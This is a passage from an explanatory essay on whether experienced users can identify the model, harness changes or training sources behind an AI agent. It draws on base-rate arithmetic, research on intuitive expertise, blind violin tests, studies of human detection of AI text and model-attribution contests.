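# Can experienced users tell which model or data source drives an AI agent?

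## What "which model drives this agent" can mean

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files and running commands, with a language model choosing each step based on the results so far. Companies sell agents under product names such as Claude Code, Codex or Copilot. The language model usually has a separate name, and the company can replace it, retrain it or change its settings without changing the product name. Many people who work with agents every day say they recognise the model from its phrasing or the way it works through a task, or notice when it changes.

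A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the spring of 2026 might have noticed one morning that it forgot why it had made an edit, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The developer might then have suspected Anthropic of running a cheaper model under the same name. Many users were unhappy with the tool in those weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

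The developer would have been right that something had changed, but wrong about what it was. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes the company made to the product. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a bug that caused the forgetfulness. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made the code worse. Anthropic says the servers that run its models were not at fault.

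Users can make three different claims about an agent: that it has changed since last week, that it is model X, or that it descends from model X or learned from its outputs. People easily confuse these claims, partly because an agent has many parts that can change.

### The parts of an agent, and what a user sees of them

The *underlying model* is the trained language model that produces the agent's text and decisions. It works in tokens, which are whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary (a word or a piece of one). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how, in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, software translates text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and software turns those back into text. A user sees the model's wording, its choices and perhaps its name in a menu, but nobody sees the model directly, because everything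 it receives and produces passes through other software.

That software is the *harness*. It consists of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tools, the memory, and the loop that runs the agent. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop and call the instructions and tools "scaffolding". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records these usages and a broader one, in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader one suits users because they encounter all these parts together.

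According to Bolin, the Codex harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools, a note on the agent's permissions, the current folder and the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or outputs a tool call, such as a command that lists files. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times in one turn. When the conversation grows too long for the model to process, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. A user can watch the commands and edits, but has a harder time telling whether a memory lapse came from the model or from the shortening.

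Codex also has separate instructions for particular models, so switching models in the menu also switches the instructions. Comparing two models inside one product therefore means comparing two combinations of model and instructions. Conversely, two products built on the same model "can feel completely different", as Hugging Face puts it, because their harnesses are designed differently.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, the *base model*, on new data or rewards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for programming as an agent, so users can see the base model in the name. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model and gives the result an unrelated name, users can't identify the base model from the name, and the question "is this model X?" has no simple yes-or-no answer.

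*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher doesn't run in the finished product, though some of its phrasing may appear there. A model can be both fine-tuned and distilled, with starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from one laboratory and training text from another laboratory's model. Users normally see neither source. Only some developers allow others to train on their models' text. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, has a setting that restricts a request to models whose makers have explicitly allowed such training.

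In *routing*, software chooses which model answers each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit hints such as "think hard about this", and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Some products now label each answer. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* says that chat users can hover over a response to see which model wrote it, and warns that people on individual plans may get models still under evaluation unless they opt out.

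Safety checks can also reroute a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automatic checks on Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available line, block some requests on cybersecurity, biology and AI development, and the app reruns many of these on an Opus model. The user gets a notice and a label, and the model menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. The checks cover files and search results as well as what the user typed, so a switch can surprise the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switches between Opus models, with flagged biology requests going from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 and some cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8. On the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model, switching happens only if the customer sets it up.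 Someone using an agent that another company built on the API depends on that company to tell them about a switch.

Finally, the question can be about the *serving settings*. The same weights can run at different numerical precision. Quantization stores the numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and may make some answers worse. OpenRouter lists levels from 32 bits down to 4, and also allows "unknown". One model name on OpenRouter often covers several hosting companies. By default, the service picks among the better ones at random, weighted by price, speed and reliability, though it tends to keep a running conversation with the same host. Two conversations started the same morning under one model name may therefore run on different machines at different precision. Parikh (2026) points out in *Forty Questions* that a host can also add its own system prompt or change the reasoning setting,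 and that any of this can change the answers while the weights stay the same. The user sees the speed, the price and sometimes a declared precision.

### Five tasks and what guessing would score

Everybody already knows that an agent's text comes from a machine, so the question most people associate with this field, whether a human or a machine wrote a text, doesn't arise. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) treats that question as a separate problem from naming the model, which is itself more than one task.

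In *closed-set attribution*, the judge picks from a list that contains the right answer. If every model appears equally often, guessing is right 50% of the time with two models, 20% with five, and about 1.1% with the 94 that Parikh uses. A score of 60% is therefore weak with two models but very strong with 94. If one model wrote 70% of the samples, a judge can score 70% by naming it every time.

In *open-set attribution*, the judge has no list of candidate models, or has one that may omit the true model. The developer with the forgetful agent faces this problem. With no list, guessing scores close to zero, since anybody can add another candidate by fine-tuning. Researchers mostly test a milder version, in which the judge has a list and can also answer "unknown". *AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on identifying models behind online services, points out that when the true model is not on the list,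 the only right response is to refuse to name one. Requiring more certainty before naming a model reduces wrong names but also rejects more models that are on the list. *DistDNA* (2026) counts both errors, accepting an unknown model as a known one and rejecting a known one as unknown. There is no single chance score for this task, because a judge who always answers "unknown" is right exactly as often as the true model is missing from the list. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) notes that most attribution studies assume a closed set, while practical cases are often open.

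*Verification* means checking a claim, such as that a service runs the model it advertises. Guessing yes or no at random would be right half the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) allow three verdicts in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or matches no model on file. They also note that the claim may concern a family of models, an exact version, one host's service or a single request, and that evidence at one level does not prove claims at the others.

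In *change detection*, the judge says whether the service has changed since an earlier time, without having to name a model. An informal judge can compare only from memory. A coin flip is again right 50% of the time. *Tracing descent or training data* means identifying the base model or teacher behind a model. If the judge only has to confirm or reject one named ancestor, guessing is right 50% of the time when half the cases are genuine. With five candidates, guessing is right 20% of the time if exactly one is correct, which may not hold because a model can have several teachers. With no list of candidates, guessing is almost never right.

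A good score on one of these tasks is a poor predictor of a good score on another. A user might tell two models apart perfectly because only one of them opens its replies with an apology, but if a third model also does this, an apology no longer identifies the first. A judge might name the right model out of five 90% of the time. If half of the samples then come from models outside the five and the judge must always give one of the five names, the score drops to 45%. A judge who answers "GPT-5.2" when the model is GPT-5.2-Codex has traced its descent correctly but missed the exact version. In the Claude Code affair, the model could have passed verification on the same days that users were right to complain.

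### Accuracy, hit rate and false alarm rate

On yes-or-no tasks, accuracy alone can be very misleading. Here are invented counts for a user who judges, on each of 200 mornings, whether the provider switched models overnight.

| | User reports a substitution | User reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model substituted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Same model as before | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

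*Accuracy* is the share of all judgements that are right, here (16 + 144) out of 200, or 80%. The *hit rate* is the share of real substitutions that the user reports, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of unchanged mornings on which the user reports a substitution, here 36 out of 180, or 20%.

This user has skill. Someone who reported substitutions on a random fifth of mornings would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 20% each, so the gap between the two rates distinguishes noticing from guessing. Accuracy is a misleading measure of this skill, because a colleague who never reported anything would be right on 180 mornings out of 200, or 90%, without catching any substitutions.

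The share of reports that are right also depends heavily on how common substitutions are. Of the user's 52 reports, 16 are right, about 31%. If the provider had substituted the model on only 2 of the 200 mornings, the same two rates would give one or two correct reports and about 40 false ones, so roughly 4% would be right. False alarms also accumulate over time. If each morning's judgement is independent, a false alarm rate of 20% gives a 67% chance of at least one false alarm in a five-day week with no substitutions. A thousand such users would send about 200 false reports on any morning without a substitution, which gives some idea of why Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback.

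### Who has reason to know

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on who is asking. A buyer who pays for a named model wants verification, and may also want to know whether a vendor's "own" model derives from another laboratory's, a use that Parikh lists separately. Security staff care because models differ in their weaknesses. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) point out in *CAPTA* that a website able to identify the model behind a visiting agent could choose an attack to suit it, and a substituted model may also be worse at checking its own edits. For security staff, a few false alarms are probably less harmful than one miss. Evaluators care because testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic explains in its guide to such tests, so a published score is little guide to the product once either part changes. A regulator investigating a complaint that a company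 sold one model and served a lesser one would have to show both that the model was substituted and that the replacement was lesser. Wang and colleagues use the term "consumer downgrade" only where a contract, a product tier or another independent ranking places the served model lower, and a lower price per token is not enough to establish that.

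## When recognition from experience can be trusted

A developer may be right that a new agent runs on GPT-5.2 even if they can only explain that it feels like GPT-5.2. People recognise many things correctly without being able to explain how, so the lack of an explanation is only weak evidence that the developer is guessing. It matters more how they learned to recognise the model and whether they ever found out when they were wrong.

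### Knowing more than one can say

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with skills such as cycling. A cyclist may have an "entirely wrong" idea of how they keep their balance and still ride well. Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. When we recognise a face, we attend to the whole face and rely on details of the eyes, mouth and chin without attending to them. We know whose face it is, but can say only vaguely how we recognise it. Polanyi later summarised this in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell".

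People can also be right for reasons other than the ones they give, so disproving the stated reason does not disprove the judgement. In an experiment that Polanyi describes, two psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect a shock after those syllables, but when asked which ones they were, they named the wrong ones. Similarly, a user might say that they recognise a model by its frequent dashes when they are really responding to the order in which it opens files. They could still recognise the model after someone instructed it to avoid dashes, but a colleague who had learned the rule about dashes from them would fail.

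Recognition also depends on how much a person gets to see. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only in a film of him walking. By analogy, someone who knows a model from watching it work through long tasks may struggle to recognise it from a single paragraph of its text.

According to Polanyi, people learn this kind of recognition by practising under a teacher, as medical students do at the bedside. Most model users have no teacher. Tacit knowledge and a confident mistake can feel the same to the person who has them, and Polanyi offers no test for telling them apart.

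### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuition often works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must provide valid cues, meaning observable signs that have a stable relationship to what they indicate. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

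Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could spot babies developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Infections produce early signs, and later tests and symptoms would have shown the nurses whether they were right. Experience can teach people who pick individual stocks very little, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

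Confidence is a poor reason to trust a judgment when these conditions aren't met. It often depends on how consistent a person's evidence seems, so several weak signs that repeat the same information can make someone very sure. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how each would do. He kept feeling certain even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

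Language models probably provide valid cues. A model's weights stay the same from one reply to the next, so characteristic phrases and working habits recur, and programs can often identify a model from its text. But users may learn cues that belong to the harness instead. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its replies short. The model stayed the same, but anyone who recognised it by its long explanations would have had reason to suspect a different one.

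Feedback is much scarcer. A developer who suspects that the provider has swapped the model usually never finds out whether they were right. Any answer tends to come late. Claude Code users who noticed a decline in March, for example, waited weeks for Anthropic's explanation.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and infected them because he did not wash his hands. A user who suspects a downgrade might similarly give the agent shorter and more irritable instructions, get worse work back and count it as confirmation.

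Practice also goes out of date, because AI companies replace their models every few months. A chess master, by contrast, may spend 10,000 hours on a game whose rules don't change. But users may not need long practice. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child doesn't need thousands of examples to tell dogs from cats. Similarly, a model with obvious habits may take only days to learn. If some habits carry over from one version to the next, users should find it easier to recognise a model's family than its exact version.

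People who switch between labelled models every day are best placed to recognise a model, because they see several attempt similar work and can immediately check their guesses against the labels. In GitHub's Copilot chat, for example, a user can guess which model wrote a response and then hover over it to check. Someone who has spent a year with one product and one model name in the menu has had plenty of practice but has little to compare that model with. Customers of an agent whose maker keeps the model secret are worse off, because they never see a label.

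Even people who switch between models every day mostly learn to name the model they are using. They get little practice at noticing unannounced changes, since the label stays the same, and almost none at judging which other models' outputs a model was trained on, since labels rarely include that information. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much less good at spotting fraud. Similarly, a developer who is excellent at judging code may be unable to tell which model wrote it, yet feel equally sure about both judgments.

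People are also inconsistent in applying the cues they know. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, and Kahneman and Klein, who discuss the study, see inconsistency in the human judgements as the only plausible explanation. So where the signs of a language model are faint, there is good reason to expect a program to be more accurate than an experienced user. But algorithms also need stable conditions, and new releases can make a program outdated just as they do a person's knowledge.

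### Old violins and new

A series of experiments with violinists illustrates that experience with labelled examples does not guarantee skill. Many violinists believe that early eighteenth-century Italian violins, especially those by Antonio Stradivari, sound better than new ones. One researcher had written that any musician could immediately tell an antique instrument from a modern one. *Preferences among old and new violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2012) tested such beliefs on 21 experienced players at a violin competition in Indianapolis.

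Researchers asked 21 violinists to compare three new violins with three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù. Together the old violins were worth about $10 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the new ones. The players wore welders' goggles in a dimly lit hotel room, and a dab of scent under each chinrest masked the smell of the instruments. The researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles, so neither person knew which was which. After 20 minutes of free comparison, 13 of the 21 players chose a new violin as the one they would most like to take home. Of the 17 who responded when asked where their chosen violin came from, seven had no idea, seven were wrong and three were right.

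Three of the ten definite answers were right, but ten answers are too few to show that the players did worse than guessing. Flipping a coin would give three or fewer right answers about one time in six. The result still fits poorly with some players' confidence. Claudia Fritz, who designed the experiment, told the American public radio station KSMU (2012) that some had been certain which violins were old and which were new.

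Critics of an earlier test objected to its hotel room setting and its choice of old violins, so the researchers ran a larger one near Paris in 2012. Ten soloists, seven of whom regularly played old Italian violins, tried six old and six new instruments in two 75-minute sessions, the second in a concert hall. Fritz, Curtin and colleagues reported in *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014) that the soloists could not tell old from new at better than chance levels. Joseph Curtin, who is also a violin maker, writes in Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris* that of 69 guesses, 33 were right, 31 were wrong and five were too vague to score. Pacific Standard's *Study Casts Doubt on Superiority of Stradivarius Violins* gives 31 right and 33 wrong, but in both counts about half the guesses were right.

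Niles (2014), in *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin*, objected that the soloists had only 30 seconds with each violin before guessing, and that they were probably tired because this took place in the last seven minutes of the second session. Violinists had often told her that an old Italian violin takes a long time, even years, to learn to play. Her objection is fair against any claim about what players could recognise after long acquaintance, but it does little to support the claim that a musician can tell immediately. Even wearing goggles, the soloists readily separated the violins they liked from those they didn't.

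Listeners did no better, even when seven soloists played their own violins with an orchestra. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017) counted 122 correct answers among 273 guesses by 39 listeners, or 44.7%. About 84% of the audience, which included violin makers and musicians, took the first violin for a new one, and about 76% took the second for an old one, according to Joseph Curtin Studios. Both majorities were wrong, so broad agreement among experienced people did not guarantee a correct answer.

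The soloists could tell instruments apart and had firm preferences, but they could not tell which instruments were old. They may have been answering an easier question than the one the researchers asked. Kahneman and Klein call this "attribute substitution". A player who believes that old violins are better may call a violin old because they like its sound. Model users could easily make the same mistake, crediting their favourite model with any good answer and suspecting a cheaper one after a bad answer.

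Violinists usually know which violin they are playing before the first note, so they can spend years hardly ever having to guess. In Slipped Disc's *how I blind-tested old violins against new*, one participant recalls expecting old instruments to be lighter, quicker to respond and purer in sound, and finding this "completely wrong". A developer who picks a model from a menu and then reads its answer gets the same sort of experience, and would learn more by guessing the model before seeing its name.

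Violins are an imperfect comparison for language models. Old Italian violins may have no common sound, in which case no amount of feedback would have helped the players, whereas models do have recurring habits. The method of comparison may matter too. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* reports that listeners favoured Stradivari violins in blind tests with recordings, where they could switch back and forth freely, but not in live tests. The paper suggests that fading memory and unequal loudness may spoil live tests. Those tests measured preference, not recognition, but memory is also a problem for a user who compares today's agent with a recollection of last week's. Keeping last week's answers and giving the agent the same prompts again would be a much better comparison.

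### How many alarms are right

Even a user much sharper than the one in the earlier example of 200 mornings will raise mostly false alarms if substitutions are rare enough. Suppose the provider substitutes the model in 20 of 1,000 sessions (2%). The user notices 90% of the substitutions and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 980 unchanged sessions. That makes 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of the alarms are right.

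In general, if *p* is the share of sessions with a substitution, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one figure at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Hit rate rises from 90% to 100% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
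| False alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 18 | about 10 | 65% |
| Substitutions rise from 2% to 10% of sessions | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Even if users caught every substitution, the 49 false alarms would remain, so an alarm would be only slightly more likely to be right. Users can't control how often a provider substitutes models, but they can take it into account, and a hunch is more credible in a product that openly routes requests between models. The false alarm rate is therefore the figure most worth improving. With substitutions in 2% of sessions and a 90% hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%, or one in 54 unchanged sessions, before an alarm was as likely to be right as wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar difficulty in lending, where few borrowers default and algorithms have largely replaced the judgement of loan officers.

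Users rarely learn their own false alarm rate. To measure it, they would have to count how often they felt the model had changed in sessions where they knew it had stayed the same. Without that count, a user whose alarms are right 65% of the time and one whose alarms are right 27% of the time may feel equally reliable.

A second check can make up for some of this. If the user in the original example tries another task in the same session and again thinks the model is a different one, the chance of a substitution rises from 27% to about 87%, assuming the same hit and false alarm rates. This also assumes that the two errors are independent, which is often doubtful when one person makes both judgements. If a difficult codebase caused the first false alarm, more work on the same code will probably cause another.

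## Controlled tests of human readers

Researchers in these tests know the right answer for every text, so they can count both misses and false alarms, which users of a live product can't do. In most of the tests, readers judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. An agent's user faces a different question, but these tests involve far more people than the few about models, and they give some idea of what kind of experience helps.

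### Human or AI

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people through the freelancing site Upwork to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Five of them went on to judge 300 articles in five batches of 60. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines and half from AI models, so guessing would be right half the time. Each AI article shared its title and subtitle with a human one, so readers could not tell them apart by topic. For every article, the readers chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph of explanation, without being told which answers were wrong.

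Four of the first five recruits either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, though their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth recruit, who edited AI-generated text every day, made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background, who all did about as well.

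The table gives each frequent user's hit rate on the AI articles and then their false alarm rate on the human ones, both as percentages.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, prompted to sound human | All 300 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 | 97 / 7 |
| 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 | 88 / 12 |
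| 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 59 / 2 |
| 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 6 |
| 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 1 |
| Majority of the five | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |

By majority vote, the five readers misjudged only one of 300 articles. Individually, they were right about 91% of the time. After OpenAI released o1-pro during the study, reader 3, who took informal writing as a sign of a human author, went from identifying nearly every AI article to identifying almost none. Reader 2 had trouble with Claude, which they had never used, and relied more than the others on particular words that AI overuses. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain reader 2's trouble, since three other readers who were new to Claude identified at least 97% of its articles.

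The frequent users most often pointed to specific vocabulary, such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic structure, including vaguely optimistic endings, and a lack of originality. The infrequent users had broader theories that were mostly wrong. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and thought correct grammar pointed to a human, although the human-written texts had more grammatical errors.

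Paraphrasing the AI articles did little to hide them from readers. The readers' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that batch, and individual readers caught between 87% and 100% of the AI ones. Fast-DetectGPT, an automatic detector, dropped from 100% to 57%, although the commercial detector Pangram still caught them all. Readers who use several kinds of cue can still rely on structure when paraphrasing removes some of the vocabulary cues.

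Readers have done much worse in larger tests. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people to judge 500 texts in ten genres, half written by humans and half by language models. After the researchers screened out poor-quality responses, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgements were right, compared with 50% for guessing. People leaned slightly towards answering "human" and found factual, structured texts easier to judge than more complex genres. Two automatic detectors scored 88% on the same material.

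Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. Participants rated news fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Their average ratings for human and machine fragments were nearly identical, and none of the six models was noticeably easier to spot.

That result is weaker than one would expect from 1,054 participants, because machines had produced about 98% of the fragments, so perhaps 50 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing. With so few, the study could detect a strong ability but easily miss a slight one. The published figures are also inconsistent, because 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each, while the paper reports a minimum of five and a median of 12. Loth and colleagues did find that people who rated themselves as more familiar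 with fake news judged the source more accurately. The correlation was 0.35, which would account for about 12% of the variation in accuracy, but it concerns familiarity with fake news, not experience with language models.

### Why the results clash

The two results differ partly because of who the researchers counted. An average over a mixed group can hide a few very accurate readers. If one person in six were as accurate as the frequent users on Russell and colleagues' first batch, and everyone else were only as accurate as the infrequent users, the group would average about 59%, the same as in *TURING*. Both results could therefore be true of the same population, though the published averages don't prove that they are.

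Selection can also make a result look stronger than it is. Russell and colleagues found their first expert by looking at the scores, and someone in any group will have the highest score. The four later recruits are better evidence because the researchers chose them for their background. All four succeeded, which is unlikely to be luck, but four people are too few to show how common the skill is among frequent users. Their success also doesn't show whether practice produced the skill, because people who edit text for a living may simply read more carefully than others.

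The kind of practice seems to matter more than the amount. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers and found that people who used AI more often were no better at spotting its writing. Expertise in language isn't enough either. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which trained applied linguists failed to distinguish human research abstracts from AI ones. By contrast, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that expert annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy over about 9,000 examples.

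The infrequent users in Russell and colleagues' study included people who used language models, but not for writing. A developer who spends the day reviewing an agent's code edits may be no better than they were at recognizing a model's prose. An editor who asks ChatGPT for a draft and then reworks it sentence by sentence knows each time that ChatGPT wrote the text, and Kahneman and Klein would expect a person to learn from that sort of experience.

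Milička and colleagues tested whether feedback helps people tell AI text from human text. They gave GPT-4o the first part of a Czech text and had it write a continuation, then showed people about 100 words of it beside the real continuation. Each participant judged 17 pairs. Those who learned the right answers only at the end of the session scored 55.4%, while those who saw the answer after every pair scored 65.1%. The second group improved during the session, although nobody had told them what to look for.

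Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. People who got no feedback were less accurate the more confident they were, and they scored below 50% at the highest level of confidence. Several were consistently wrong, probably because they had picked a false rule and never had reason to drop it. With feedback, the most confident answers were the most accurate. Neither group was more confident on average, so an outsider could not have identified the better judges by how sure they sounded.

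Studies also differ a lot in how much text they give readers. A hundred words may contain none of the patterns that identify a model. Readers in Russell and colleagues' study had whole articles and had to justify each answer in writing, which forced them to read closely. Length and effort can't fully explain that study's results, however, because the infrequent users read the same articles and also had to write justifications.

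Pooling votes makes good judges look nearly perfect but does little for weak ones. If five people are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be wrong on about two articles in 300, close to the one error that occurred. Five people who are each right 59% of the time would reach only 67%. Pooling therefore explains the rise from very good to almost perfect accuracy, but most of the gap between the studies comes from how accurate the individual readers were.

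On average, the frequent users identified 87% of the AI articles and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the human ones. They were about as accurate as the hypothetical user in the previous section, so most of their alarms would also be false if only 2% of articles came from AI. The majority vote did much better, with no false alarms on 150 human articles, though that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

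### Which model

Being able to spot AI writing doesn't necessarily mean being able to tell one model from another. Most of the frequent users spotted Claude's articles as easily as GPT-4o's, including readers who had never used Claude. They must have relied largely on features the two models share, which can't help anyone tell which of the two wrote a text. Reader 2's difficulty with Claude suggests that this reader's knowledge was more model-specific, but nobody asked the readers to name the model.

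The closest thing to a direct test comes from researchers who tried their own task by hand. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program that picked the right model out of five for 97.1% of texts. When the researchers tried to tell two models apart by eye, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. They were studying these very differences, which suggests that other readers would struggle to recognise a model at a glance.

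It is also very thin evidence. The university's article omits the number of judges and the number of texts. Someone who guesses will get at least 13 out of 20 right (65%) about one time in eight, but at least 65 out of 100 less than one time in 500. Without these numbers, 60% to 70% could mean a modest skill or almost none. The article also omits how much labelled text the researchers had studied before they tried.

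Software now does far better without a list of candidates, at least at identifying the company. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, though it hardly ever named the exact model. The texts therefore contain enough information to identify the company, but this result doesn't show whether people can learn to use it.

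No known controlled study has asked experienced users to name the model behind a working agent. Experiments with single texts are a poor substitute, and could overstate or understate how well users would do. An agent's user sees much more than a paragraph of prose, including which files the model opens first and how it reacts when a command fails. Seeing a model in action may make it easier to recognise, as with Fuchs and the film of Gold. But the harness shapes much of what the user sees, and much agent work produces little prose.

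Researchers could test this by running several models inside the same harness, hiding the names, and asking regular users to identify the model after each task. They would have to repeat the test in a second harness to check that people had learned the model's habits and not just how it behaves in one harness. With five equally common models, a user would need about 13 right answers in 40 sessions to make luck an unlikely explanation.

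### Matching fine-tuned models to their base models

People have competed directly with programs at identifying which base model a fine-tuned model came from. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-week contest that opened at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2022. Contestants had to match each of 12 anonymous fine-tuned models to one of 11 named base models or answer that none of them fitted, so guessing would get about one right. They could query the anonymous models only by sending text and reading the continuation, but they could study the base models as much as they liked.

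Thirteen teams submitted answers. The organisers ranked them by the number of correct matches and broke ties in favour of teams that had sent fewer queries to the anonymous models. They also ran their own automated method for comparison.

| Entry | Method | Correct out of 12 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | Manual | 7 | 1,212 |
| Second place | Manual | 6 | 168 |
| Third place | Manual | 6 | 244 |
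| Fourth place | Automated | 6 | 1,084 |
| Organisers' comparison | Automated | 6 | 500,000 |

The manual entries won, but by a single match. Their clearer advantage was that they needed fewer queries. The second-placed team did as well with 168 queries as the organisers' program did with half a million. The fourth-placed team trained a neural network to tell the base models' outputs apart, then applied it to the anonymous models. Another automated entry, which measured how similar the outputs were to each other, got only three right.

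The "manual" methods were deliberate tests, not recognition by feel. Contestants asked about the current president and COVID-19 to find out when a model's training data ended, and they tried prompts in Chinese and Indic languages because the base models had learned different languages. They also sent the same prompt to an anonymous model and a candidate base model and looked for the same continuation. Two contestants noticed that a couple of the anonymous models loaded slowly and often failed to answer, and matched them to the largest base models on the list. Someone who had never used any of these models could have done most of this from the public documentation.

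Some matches were also much easier than others. Nine of the 13 teams identified the bases of a model that wrote computer code and one that produced repetitive text, because each shared this obvious trait with its base. Nobody identified the base of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on medical research about COVID-19, and only one team spotted the model that descended from none of the candidates. Merkhofer and colleagues doubt that the manual methods would work with a longer list of base models, especially if those models were trained on the same data. The results are evidence that careful investigation can work with a short list of very different candidates, but four years later they provide little evidence about today's models.

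### Guessing the data source

Contestants in that challenge did not have to say which texts a model had learned from. Two other studies have come closer to testing this by showing people samples from large training datasets and asking which dataset each came from.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, gave 20 machine-learning researchers 100 images each and asked which of three datasets, YFCC, CC or DataComp, each image came from. Participants had unlimited time and could browse labelled images from all three datasets while they decided. They averaged 45.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and only two scored above 50%. A neural network scored 84.7%.

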